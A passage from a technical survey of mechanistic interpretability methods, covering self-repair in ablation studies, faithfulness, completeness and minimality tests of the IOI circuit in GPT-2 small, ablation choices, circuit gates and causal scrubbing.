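This kind of compensation, now usually called self-repair, also occurs outside IOI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.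 Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

When a layer is ablated, later layers can partly compensate for it, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top token's logit than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, restoring about 70% of the drop in the logit.

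Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Ablating a component can have zero total effect even when nothing takes over its role. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component x that copies the input u, and an output y that equals x plus a correction from later layers. If the correction is always −x, the later layers cancel x, and y is 0 with or without it. If the correction is 0 normally and u when x is ablated, the later layers replace x, and y is always u. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but x's information reaches the output only in the second.

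Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens run through the open model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and removing the head improved the prediction.

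Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is larger when the vector is longer. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, which lowers the factor to S′ and amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. They measured S/S′ for one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where that head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation, so the amount of repair also depends on the replacement value.

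Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. On their account, a downstream component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the position of the upstream activation on their scale, and own and γ are fixed for the component. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −2. In a normal run, at λ = 1, it contributes −1 and so works against the answer. When an ablation moves the upstream signal to λ = 0, it contributes 1. It seems to have switched on as a backup, yet it has followed the same rule throughout.

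They tested this mainly on judging statements true or false, in four models. Of 81 downstream neurons and similar small units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes. At least for those seven, this counts against the view that a backup stays inactive until another component fails. A component can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution, and the backups' combined direct contribution in Gong and colleagues' experiment was positive before any removal. The negative slopes therefore don't mean that the backups normally oppose the right answer.

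Other models also show opposition in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output. When they removed the earlier layer's output from the next layer's input, the opposition could turn into support, most strongly in the early layers. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the IOI backups.

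Results from Pythia-410M suggest that backup heads can be triggered indirectly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten of the model's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backups' response, so whatever triggered it must have reached them at least partly by another route.

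### The minimality criterion

Redundancy makes it hard to list only the heads that a circuit needs. Suppose two groups of heads can each do the task alone. Removing any one head has no effect because the other group still works, so a test that removes heads one at a time would reject every head in both groups. Yet without any test of necessity, a circuit could include the whole network.

Wang and colleagues deal with both problems by removing a set K of other heads before testing the head in question. Their minimality criterion requires that for every head v in a circuit C there is some K, not containing v, that makes

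|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

large, where F is the average logit difference. For a head in C₁, K can be the whole of C₂. Removing the head then destroys the behaviour, and the head earns its place. (The study's main text misprints the formula, but the caption of the figure with the results has it right.)

For most heads in the IOI circuit, K consisted of other members of the same class. All 26 heads passed, with scores of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The scores vary a great deal:

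| Head tested | Logit difference without K | Without K and the head | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, Duplicate Token | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 9.6, Name Mover | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0, Backup Name Mover | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Head 9.6 passes even though removing it improved the circuit's performance, because the formula takes an absolute value and so counts a head that hinders the task as much as one that helps. With the other two Name Movers already removed, 9.6 worked against the name it is supposed to promote. Head 9.0's score is hard to judge without knowing what an irrelevant head would get.

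Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built such a baseline for connections between components. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the change, repeating this for 10,000 connections. To pass, a connection in the original circuit had to matter more than about 90% of these presumably useless ones. The IOI circuit failed, and they could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on how well it matched the model. This is compatible with the earlier result because they did not disable possible substitutes before removing connections. A connection that matters only when a backup is needed would therefore look unnecessary.

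Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size, as it should. But when the replacement activations came from similar sentences with the key words changed, removing the circuit also did more damage than replacing every connection in the model. This second result disappeared under zero ablation. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a researcher has removed.

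### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a flawless ablation experiment can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, disabled them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game.

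Jonas and Kording call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor", one whose loss stops only that game, "grossly misleading" because no transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors make up simple devices such as adders, and a game fails if it depends on a device that no longer works. The experiment identified which transistors each game needed but did not show what any of them did. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, makes the same point with a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. A neuropsychologist finds that those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards. The neuropsychologist can map the necessary parts this way but still doesn't know how a computer works.

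Neuropsychologists have a stricter test, double dissociation, which Mechanistic Validity recommends for neural networks. Removing circuit A should impair task X but not task Y, and removing circuit B should impair Y but not X. This guards against mistaking a bottleneck for a specialised mechanism. For example, ablating the residual stream at an early layer damages almost everything the model does, including IOI. But double dissociation can rule out a general bottleneck without identifying what either part does, since a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would pass as a pair. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic, instead of running a whole game.

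A positive result supports the narrow causal claim that removing the head changes this measure by this amount on these sentences, with this replacement value. Mechanistic Validity calls for researchers to report at least two measures of behaviour and the effect of removing an equal number of random components. Even then, the result does not establish what job the head does, whether it is specific to the task, or whether another component could replace it.

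A null result supports an even weaker conclusion. The model may not use the head, or it may have a backup for it, or the reference sentences may have preserved the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Before dropping a head from an explanation, a researcher should at least repeat the test with different reference sentences and with the likely backups removed.

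## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour

Ablating a head tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A circuit must also be sufficient to produce the behaviour, which researchers test by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A set of heads can fail this test even if each is necessary, because they may rely on other parts that nobody has found.

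### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness puts a number on this test. Wang and colleagues define it as

|F(M) − F(C)|

where M is the whole model and F is, as before, the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit, and also ablate the circuit's own heads at token positions where they play no part in it. The smaller the gap, the more faithful the circuit.

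A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Take again the model in which C₁ and C₂ can each do the task alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one works and 0 when neither does. C₁ alone also gives 3, as the full model does, so its faithfulness gap is 0. But the model also runs C₂ on every sentence, so an explanation covering only C₁ omits half the mechanism.

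Their completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and the model should leave them with similar scores.

| Proposed circuit | Removed from both (K) | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
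| C₁ and C₂ | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C₁ leaves the smaller circuit with nothing, while the model carries on with C₂. The larger circuit matches the model whatever K is.

When K is empty, the completeness gap is the same as the faithfulness gap. In a LessWrong post on these criteria, Niels and Iván object that a circuit can therefore fail completeness just by being unfaithful. In one of their examples, node A does the task alone, but the model also contains two nodes that always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. A circuit made of A and the +1 node gives wrong answers and counts as incomplete, but deleting the +1 node makes it complete. A researcher who took "incomplete" to mean that something was missing might never try deleting a node.

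Another of their examples has a backup component, like those in the IOI circuit. The task needs A and B₁, and B₂ takes over if B₁ fails. The circuit {A, B₁} scores 1, as the model does. Removing B₁ from both lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 but leaves the model's at 1. A complete circuit must therefore include every backup. Niels and Iván think one could argue for or against this requirement. It makes sense if the explanation should predict what happens when someone edits the model, but less so if it only has to describe an ordinary run.

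### The scores of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. But in an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that removing head 9.9 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, which implies that the intact circuit recovers only 74%. They don't explain the discrepancy.

A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, too many to check them all for completeness. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They removed ten random sets of heads, then whole classes such as the Name Movers, and both kinds of removal gave small gaps. They also ran a greedy search, which builds K by drawing ten random heads at each step and adding the one that makes the gap largest. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. Because the search considers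 only a sample of heads at each step, larger gaps may exist.

The greedy sets are hard to interpret because they mix classes of heads. One contains a Negative Name Mover Head, an Induction Head and both Previous Token Heads. A large gap for a single class would have suggested that the model had unlisted heads with the same function, but a gap for a mixed set doesn't indicate what is missing.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads. It has no Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads, and only two heads each from the Induction and Duplicate Token classes. The version of the paper that counts 26 heads reports a faithfulness score of 0.1 for this circuit, "comparable to the full circuit". It is unclear whether 0.1 is a difference in logits, in which case the simpler circuit matches the model better than the full one does, or a fraction of the model's score, in which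 case the full circuit's figure is 13%. Either way, faithfulness gives no reason to prefer 26 heads to 13. One likely explanation is that Backup heads raise the logit difference and Negative Name Movers lower it, so leaving out both causes errors that partly cancel.

Completeness partly distinguishes the two circuits. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model kept a much higher score than the simpler circuit. For example, when the Name Movers are removed, the model still has its backups, but the simpler circuit has none. The 26-head circuit is a better account of the model than the 13-head one, but neither passes the hardest test, the greedy search, which found similarly large gaps between model and circuit in both cases.

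### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, investigated how far such scores depend on the details of the ablation. They identify six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLPs or into single neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections between them, or entire paths from input to output
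- what replacement value to use
- whether to treat each token position separately
- whether to damage a run on the original prompt or repair a run on a changed one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices combine into four tests. On the original prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. On a changed prompt, copying in the circuit's original activations should restore the behaviour, and copying in all the other original activations should not. The preserving and restoring tests can give different results, even though both seem to show whether the circuit is enough. Activations copied into the circuit's heads can affect the output through connections outside the circuit, and ablating all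 those connections prevents this.

For IOI, Miller and colleagues used the test that preserves the behaviour and measured the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, then varied the details of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
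| Ablate at every token position, without distinguishing between them | Lower |
| Compute the means from more reference sentences | Higher |
| Test on sentences that name the giver first instead of the receiver | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score below 0% means that the circuit ranks the repeated name above the right one. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, since the circuit then ranks the right name first by a wider margin than the model does.

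Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at those positions matches their description better and gives a median score well over 100%. If they had used this test, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

They also computed their averages from only about seven reference sentences per template. An average over so few sentences may still reflect the particular names in them, which could be why the score rises with more sentences.

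The effect of name order appears in other circuits too. In a 2026 study of how circuits depend on the dataset, Rai and colleagues used an automated method to find four IOI circuits in GPT-2, each from a different kind of sentence. All four scored higher when the giver's name came first, even the circuit found only on sentences where the receiver's name came first, which scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on the others.

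Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the "docstring" circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. When they ablated connections, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The original researchers had resampled whole heads, so either of these tests could have changed their confidence in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformers, to check whether a circuit has one correct form at all. Because the program is known, every step of the computation is known too. One such model takes a string and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in this model carries only the codes for token positions, which are the same for every string. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which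 destroys the codes, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces them with identical ones.

An earlier evaluation of three automated methods compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, even though the methods used or approximated resample ablation. All three seemed to miss connections. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that resample ablation requires, each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

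They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation and the measure. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and asks how the model picks between the two names. They are firmer that researchers who describe a circuit by its connections should ablate connections, and that those who specify token positions should keep to those positions in the test.

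### Averages and measures

The averaging that the IOI study's reviewer objected to can make a poor match look perfect. Suppose a model and a circuit have these logit differences on three sentences:

| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Absolute gap | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 300% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 153% |

Wang and colleagues' measure gives a perfect score because both averages are 3. But the circuit gives the same answer with the same confidence every time, so it doesn't explain why the model is less confident on some sentences than others. The absolute gap between the model and the circuit averages 1.33 per sentence, which shows the mismatch.

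Averaging the percentages instead can let one sentence dominate the result. If the model's logit difference on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit scores 30,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size for IOI, and even among the middle half of the sentences, scores differed by up to 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average, since a circuit that explains a behaviour should match the model on most individual prompts.

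Some of this spread comes from the model itself. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, puts the standard deviation of GPT-2's logit difference at around 30% of its mean. He suspects that different names trigger different structures in the model. If so, a single circuit for all names could be accurate only on average.

Since the logit difference ignores every word except the two names, a circuit can match it and still make "the" the most likely next word. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the whole vocabulary into account:

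Σ p(t) log [ p(t) / q(t) ]

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Its drawback is that it also counts differences on tokens unrelated to the task.

Accuracy is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure how close the model came to a mistake. A circuit that favoured "Mary" by a logit difference of 0.1 on every sentence would have perfect accuracy on the choice between the names but recover only 3% of the average logit difference.

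A circuit's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, which depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about one third, the same as random guessing. With resample ablation, accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and so favoured a wrong answer. A circuit with 33% accuracy would therefore look useless against the first baseline and partly successful against the second.

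### Statistical tests of six circuits

There is no obvious threshold for deciding whether a circuit with a gap of 0.46 passes. Besides the minimality test that the IOI circuit failed, Shi and colleagues devised two other strict tests that give a yes or no answer.

Their equivalence test compares the circuit with the model one example at a time. If the two are equally good at the task, each should score higher than the other about half the time. A circuit passes unless the data show that it outscores the model less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. The size of the differences doesn't matter, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every sentence fails, but one that scores 3 above it on half the sentences and 3 below it on the rest passes.

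The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's scores with the full model's. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent. If the remaining model still tends to do better on sentences on which the full model scores well, some information about the task must have survived outside the circuit.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The four were the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, and a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to complete phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

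| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass all three tests when the model contains a clean, separate mechanism. No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, and the only two that passed any test came from very small transformers. Passes on equivalence and independence are weaker evidence than failures, because a pass means only that the data did not reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

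A more lenient test compares each circuit with random ones. Shi and colleagues built these by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit reached a chosen size. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. For the induction and docstring circuits, the figure was 30%. The circuits clearly capture something real, but this test is easy to pass, since a random circuit can include most of the model and still lack one essential connection.

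When Shi and colleagues deleted connections from the IOI circuit one after another, its faithfulness sometimes rose instead of falling. They cite the heads that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers, as an example of the complexity behind this. Leaving out a part that the model uses can therefore improve a circuit's faithfulness score.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The example of two circuits joined by OR is one case of a more general problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, a component works only if all its inputs do. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution to the total. With two inputs that each supply 1, the outputs are:

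| Gate | Both inputs intact | One intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Noising starts with both inputs intact and breaks one. This changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not an OR gate, so neither input to the OR gate seems to matter. Denoising starts with both inputs broken and restores one. This changes the output of an OR or ADDER gate but not an AND gate.

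Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, but they differ in how much of an OR gate they find. Some estimate each connection's effect in the intact model and miss both inputs. Others test connections one at a time and permanently remove those that have no effect. These methods remove the first input they test and keep the second, because the gate then depends on it, so the order of testing determines which input ends up in the circuit.

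Chen and colleagues show that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A search for small, faithful circuits therefore tends to discard redundant parts even though the model uses them.

Chen and colleagues define "completeness" differently from Wang and colleagues. They remove the circuit from the model and measure how much performance falls. On this definition, the smallest complete circuit must include every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate, because removing one input is enough to break an AND gate. Such a circuit couldn't do the task alone, so it would fail Wang and colleagues' criterion even when K is empty.

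To find all three kinds of gate, Chen and colleagues run a noising search and a denoising search and combine the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. They checked this classification on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two inputs to the same component:

- For AND gates, removing one input did about as much damage as removing two.
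- For OR gates, removing one had little effect.
- For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

They then added the combined search to three existing methods and tested it on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of between 100 and 5,000 connections. Removing the new circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The two sets of circuits were about equally faithful, so measuring faithfulness alone would have shown no benefit from the more complete search.

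The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the average disagreement fell by about 22 connections with one method and 90 with another. So some of the variation between circuits for the same task seems to come from arbitrary choices among the inputs to OR gates.

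The gates fit what Wang and colleagues had inferred about the heads. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always come from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually join heads with different functions. The classification depends on the two searches finding similar numbers of connections. If noising finds many more, some ADDER connections will be misclassified as AND connections. The gates are also an idealisation, because real components produce continuous values.

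### Necessary heads and sufficient circuits

In models that answer questions about images, a component can be necessary for a behaviour but far from sufficient, much like a single input to an AND gate. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) studied three of these models on questions such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. They made pairs of images with the two objects' positions swapped, and patched each attention head's output from one image into the run on the other. They ranked the heads by how far this restored the first image's answer, then built circuits of increasing size, starting with the highest-ranked heads.

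They scored the circuits with a normalised form of faithfulness:

[F(H) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

where F(H) is the average logit difference when only the heads in H are working, and F(∅) is the figure with every head ablated, so that 1 is again a perfect match.

| Model | Attention heads in the language part | Heads whose ablation removes at least 90% of the effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 |
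| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 |

Keeping only the top-ranked heads gave a score of zero for most circuit sizes. The score rose above 0.5 only when 71% to 100% of the heads were active. A few heads are therefore necessary, but they depend on most of the others. These few heads are still useful for controlling the models, since amplifying their signals raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

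This result does not rule out a small sufficient circuit. Stöhr and colleagues considered only sets built from a single ranking. That ranking scored each head alone, so heads that matter only in combination could rank low. Their ablation was also harsher than the one in the IOI study. They appear to have replaced each head's output with one average for all text tokens and another for all image tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each template and token position, which preserved the grammar of the sentence. Without grammatical information, a model might fail to parse the question, whatever it had computed about left and right.

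Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as when it continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Their circuit has just one attention head and 18 neurons (individual MLP units). Ten of the neurons process the subject's number, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons influence the verb form. Yao and colleagues report that the circuit is 83% sufficient and 78% necessary.

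Both figures come from the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. On singular sentences, the model favours "is" by 3.48. Mean-ablating the circuit reduces this to 0.76, a fall of 78%. To measure sufficiency, Yao and colleagues ran the model on the singular sentence but copied in the circuit's activations from the plural one. The model then favoured "are" by 2.29. Changing the whole sentence to the plural makes it favour "are" by 3.48, so the swap produced 83% of the full change:

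(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 0.83

During this test, the rest of the model was working normally, so it could still process the grammar of the sentence and recognise that a verb should come next. The 83% means that the circuit controls which form of the verb the model prefers, not that 18 neurons and a head could produce agreement by themselves. In Miller and colleagues' terms, this tests whether a circuit can restore a behaviour, whereas Stöhr and colleagues tested whether a circuit could preserve one with every other head ablated. The two tests could give different results even on the same circuit.

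Yao and colleagues chose their measure because it is hard to decide what counts as "everything else" when testing single neurons. They compared the circuit with a larger set of parts along the same route, made up of the head and all the neurons in 14 MLP layers at the relevant positions. That set has about 6,000 times as many neurons but is only slightly more sufficient, at 88%. On other sentences, taken from Wikipedia, the small circuit was still 82% sufficient and 73% necessary.

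They do not present the circuit as the model's complete mechanism for agreement. Another attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject's number. They leave out the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject disrupts the model too broadly. They suspect this layer constructs the number signal that the circuit then transports.

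## Testing the proposed algorithm

A circuit's score does not depend on how researchers label its heads, so they need a separate test for the claim that GPT-2 small finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the other. Testing this algorithm on new sentences helps, including ones on which it should fail, but cannot distinguish it from another algorithm that always gives the same output. Researchers have to intervene on the intermediate steps to tell the two apart.

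If an attention head passes on only one fact about a sentence, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other sentence that shares that fact. If swapping the two outputs changes the model's answer, the head was also passing on something else.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022), in *Causal scrubbing*, built a general procedure from such swaps at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

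1. Draw the model's computation as a graph. Draw the hypothesis as a second, usually smaller graph, and state which part of the model carries out each of its nodes.
2. Pick a reference input. Its correct answer is the target for the run.
3. Start at the output and work back. For each part of the model that the hypothesis covers, pick another input at random for which the matching node has the same value, and use the part's activation on that input. Then do the same for whatever feeds into that part.
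4. Give every part outside the hypothesis an activation from a random input.
5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with the intact model's.

A head that feeds two others may need a different input for each, so the researcher first rewrites the graph as a tree, with a separate copy of the head on every path to the output.

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the reference sentence, and a simplified version of the IOI account as the hypothesis. The S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Mover Heads only where the repeated name first appeared, the Name Movers copy the name in the other position, and no other route matters. Each part can then take its activation from a different sentence:

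| Part of the model | What it carries, if the hypothesis is right | Possible source of its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the S-Inhibition Heads | The repeated name came second | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to |
| Duplicate Token and Induction Heads feeding them | The repeated name came second | When Tom and Kate went to the store, Kate gave a drink to |
| What the Name Movers read at the first name | "Mary" | When Mary and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to |
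| What the Name Movers read at the second name | "John" | When Anna and John went to the store, John gave a drink to |
| Every other head | Nothing relevant | Any sentence from the template |

The run now mixes at least five sentences. If the hypothesis is right, the Name Movers still attend less to the second position, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same. But in GPT-2 small, part of that difference should disappear, because the S-Inhibition Heads also pass on the repeated name itself, which in this run is "Bob".

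A worse hypothesis should lose more of the logit difference. Suppose a researcher believed that the S-Inhibition Heads passed on only the name, not its position. The researcher could then replace the heads' output with their output on "When John and Kate went to the store, John gave a drink to". This prompt has the right name in the wrong position, so the Name Movers should attend less to "Mary", and the logit difference should shrink or even change sign.

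Chan and colleagues take replacement activations from real inputs because zeros and means can hide a part's contribution. They describe a hypothetical model that relies on modules M1 and M2 but has learned, through dropout, to use M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Setting M2's output to zero makes the model switch to M3, so M2 seems irrelevant. Replacing it with M2's activation from another input makes the model use the wrong information without switching to M3, so performance falls.

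They usually report the result as a percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the model's prediction error:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. Chan and colleagues warn against reading the percentage of loss recovered as a true fraction, since it can be negative or exceed 100%. A high percentage can also hide a large gap between the original and scrubbed models. If the random loss is 10, the original model's loss is 2.1 and the scrubbed model's loss is 2.6, the hypothesis recovers 94% of the loss, yet a much smaller model might also reach 2.6.

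### Induction heads and the IOI circuit

Redwood's researchers used causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about the induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has already mentioned Mr Dursley and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head at the second "urs" should attend to the earlier "ley" and copy it. On tokens where such copying tends to help, the model's loss was 0.160. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of that increase they avoided when they scrubbed the model according to it.

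The test started from the standard account of induction heads, in which a first-layer head records each token's predecessor and the induction head uses only that record and the tokens themselves.

| Claim about the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Their values come only from the token embeddings | 90% |
| Their keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Their queries come only from the token embeddings | 51% |
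| All three together | 35% |

The account omitted several other sources of information. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads use. The induction heads' queries and keys also depend on the last three tokens, so a head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match an earlier passage. Including these sources raised the score to 76%. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token, and treating them as if they attended to the current token raised the score to 86%. A looser version, which left those heads untouched, reached 91%. The researchers summarise the refined account as explaining 89%.

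Variengien scrubbed the IOI circuit in two ways. He first let the real sentence reach the output only through the circuit's heads, at the positions and through the queries, keys and values in the study's diagram, with all MLPs along the way working normally. Everything else received a sentence from the same template with different names. The model kept 50% of its logit difference. He then allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, apart from some unrestricted paths from the embeddings, and the figure fell to 22%.

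Results varied widely from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But with 100 samples, the standard error of each average is only about six points, so the drop from 50% to 22% is probably not due to chance.

Variengien gives two reasons why even the first figure is well below the study's 87%. First, resample ablation does more damage here than mean ablation. Second, scrubbing restricts paths, whereas the original test restricted only heads, so the Name Movers could receive the Induction Heads' correct output by any route, including routes missing from the diagram. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the study's claims. His best guess is that the circuit is among the best small sets of paths, and that many other paths also matter but cannot be described briefly.

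Neither the induction-head test nor Variengien's checked what information the heads pass on. The hypotheses only listed which paths matter, so the swaps were in effect resample ablations of all the other paths. The 22% figure is evidence against the circuit's list of paths, but it has little bearing on whether the paths left intact carry names and positions.

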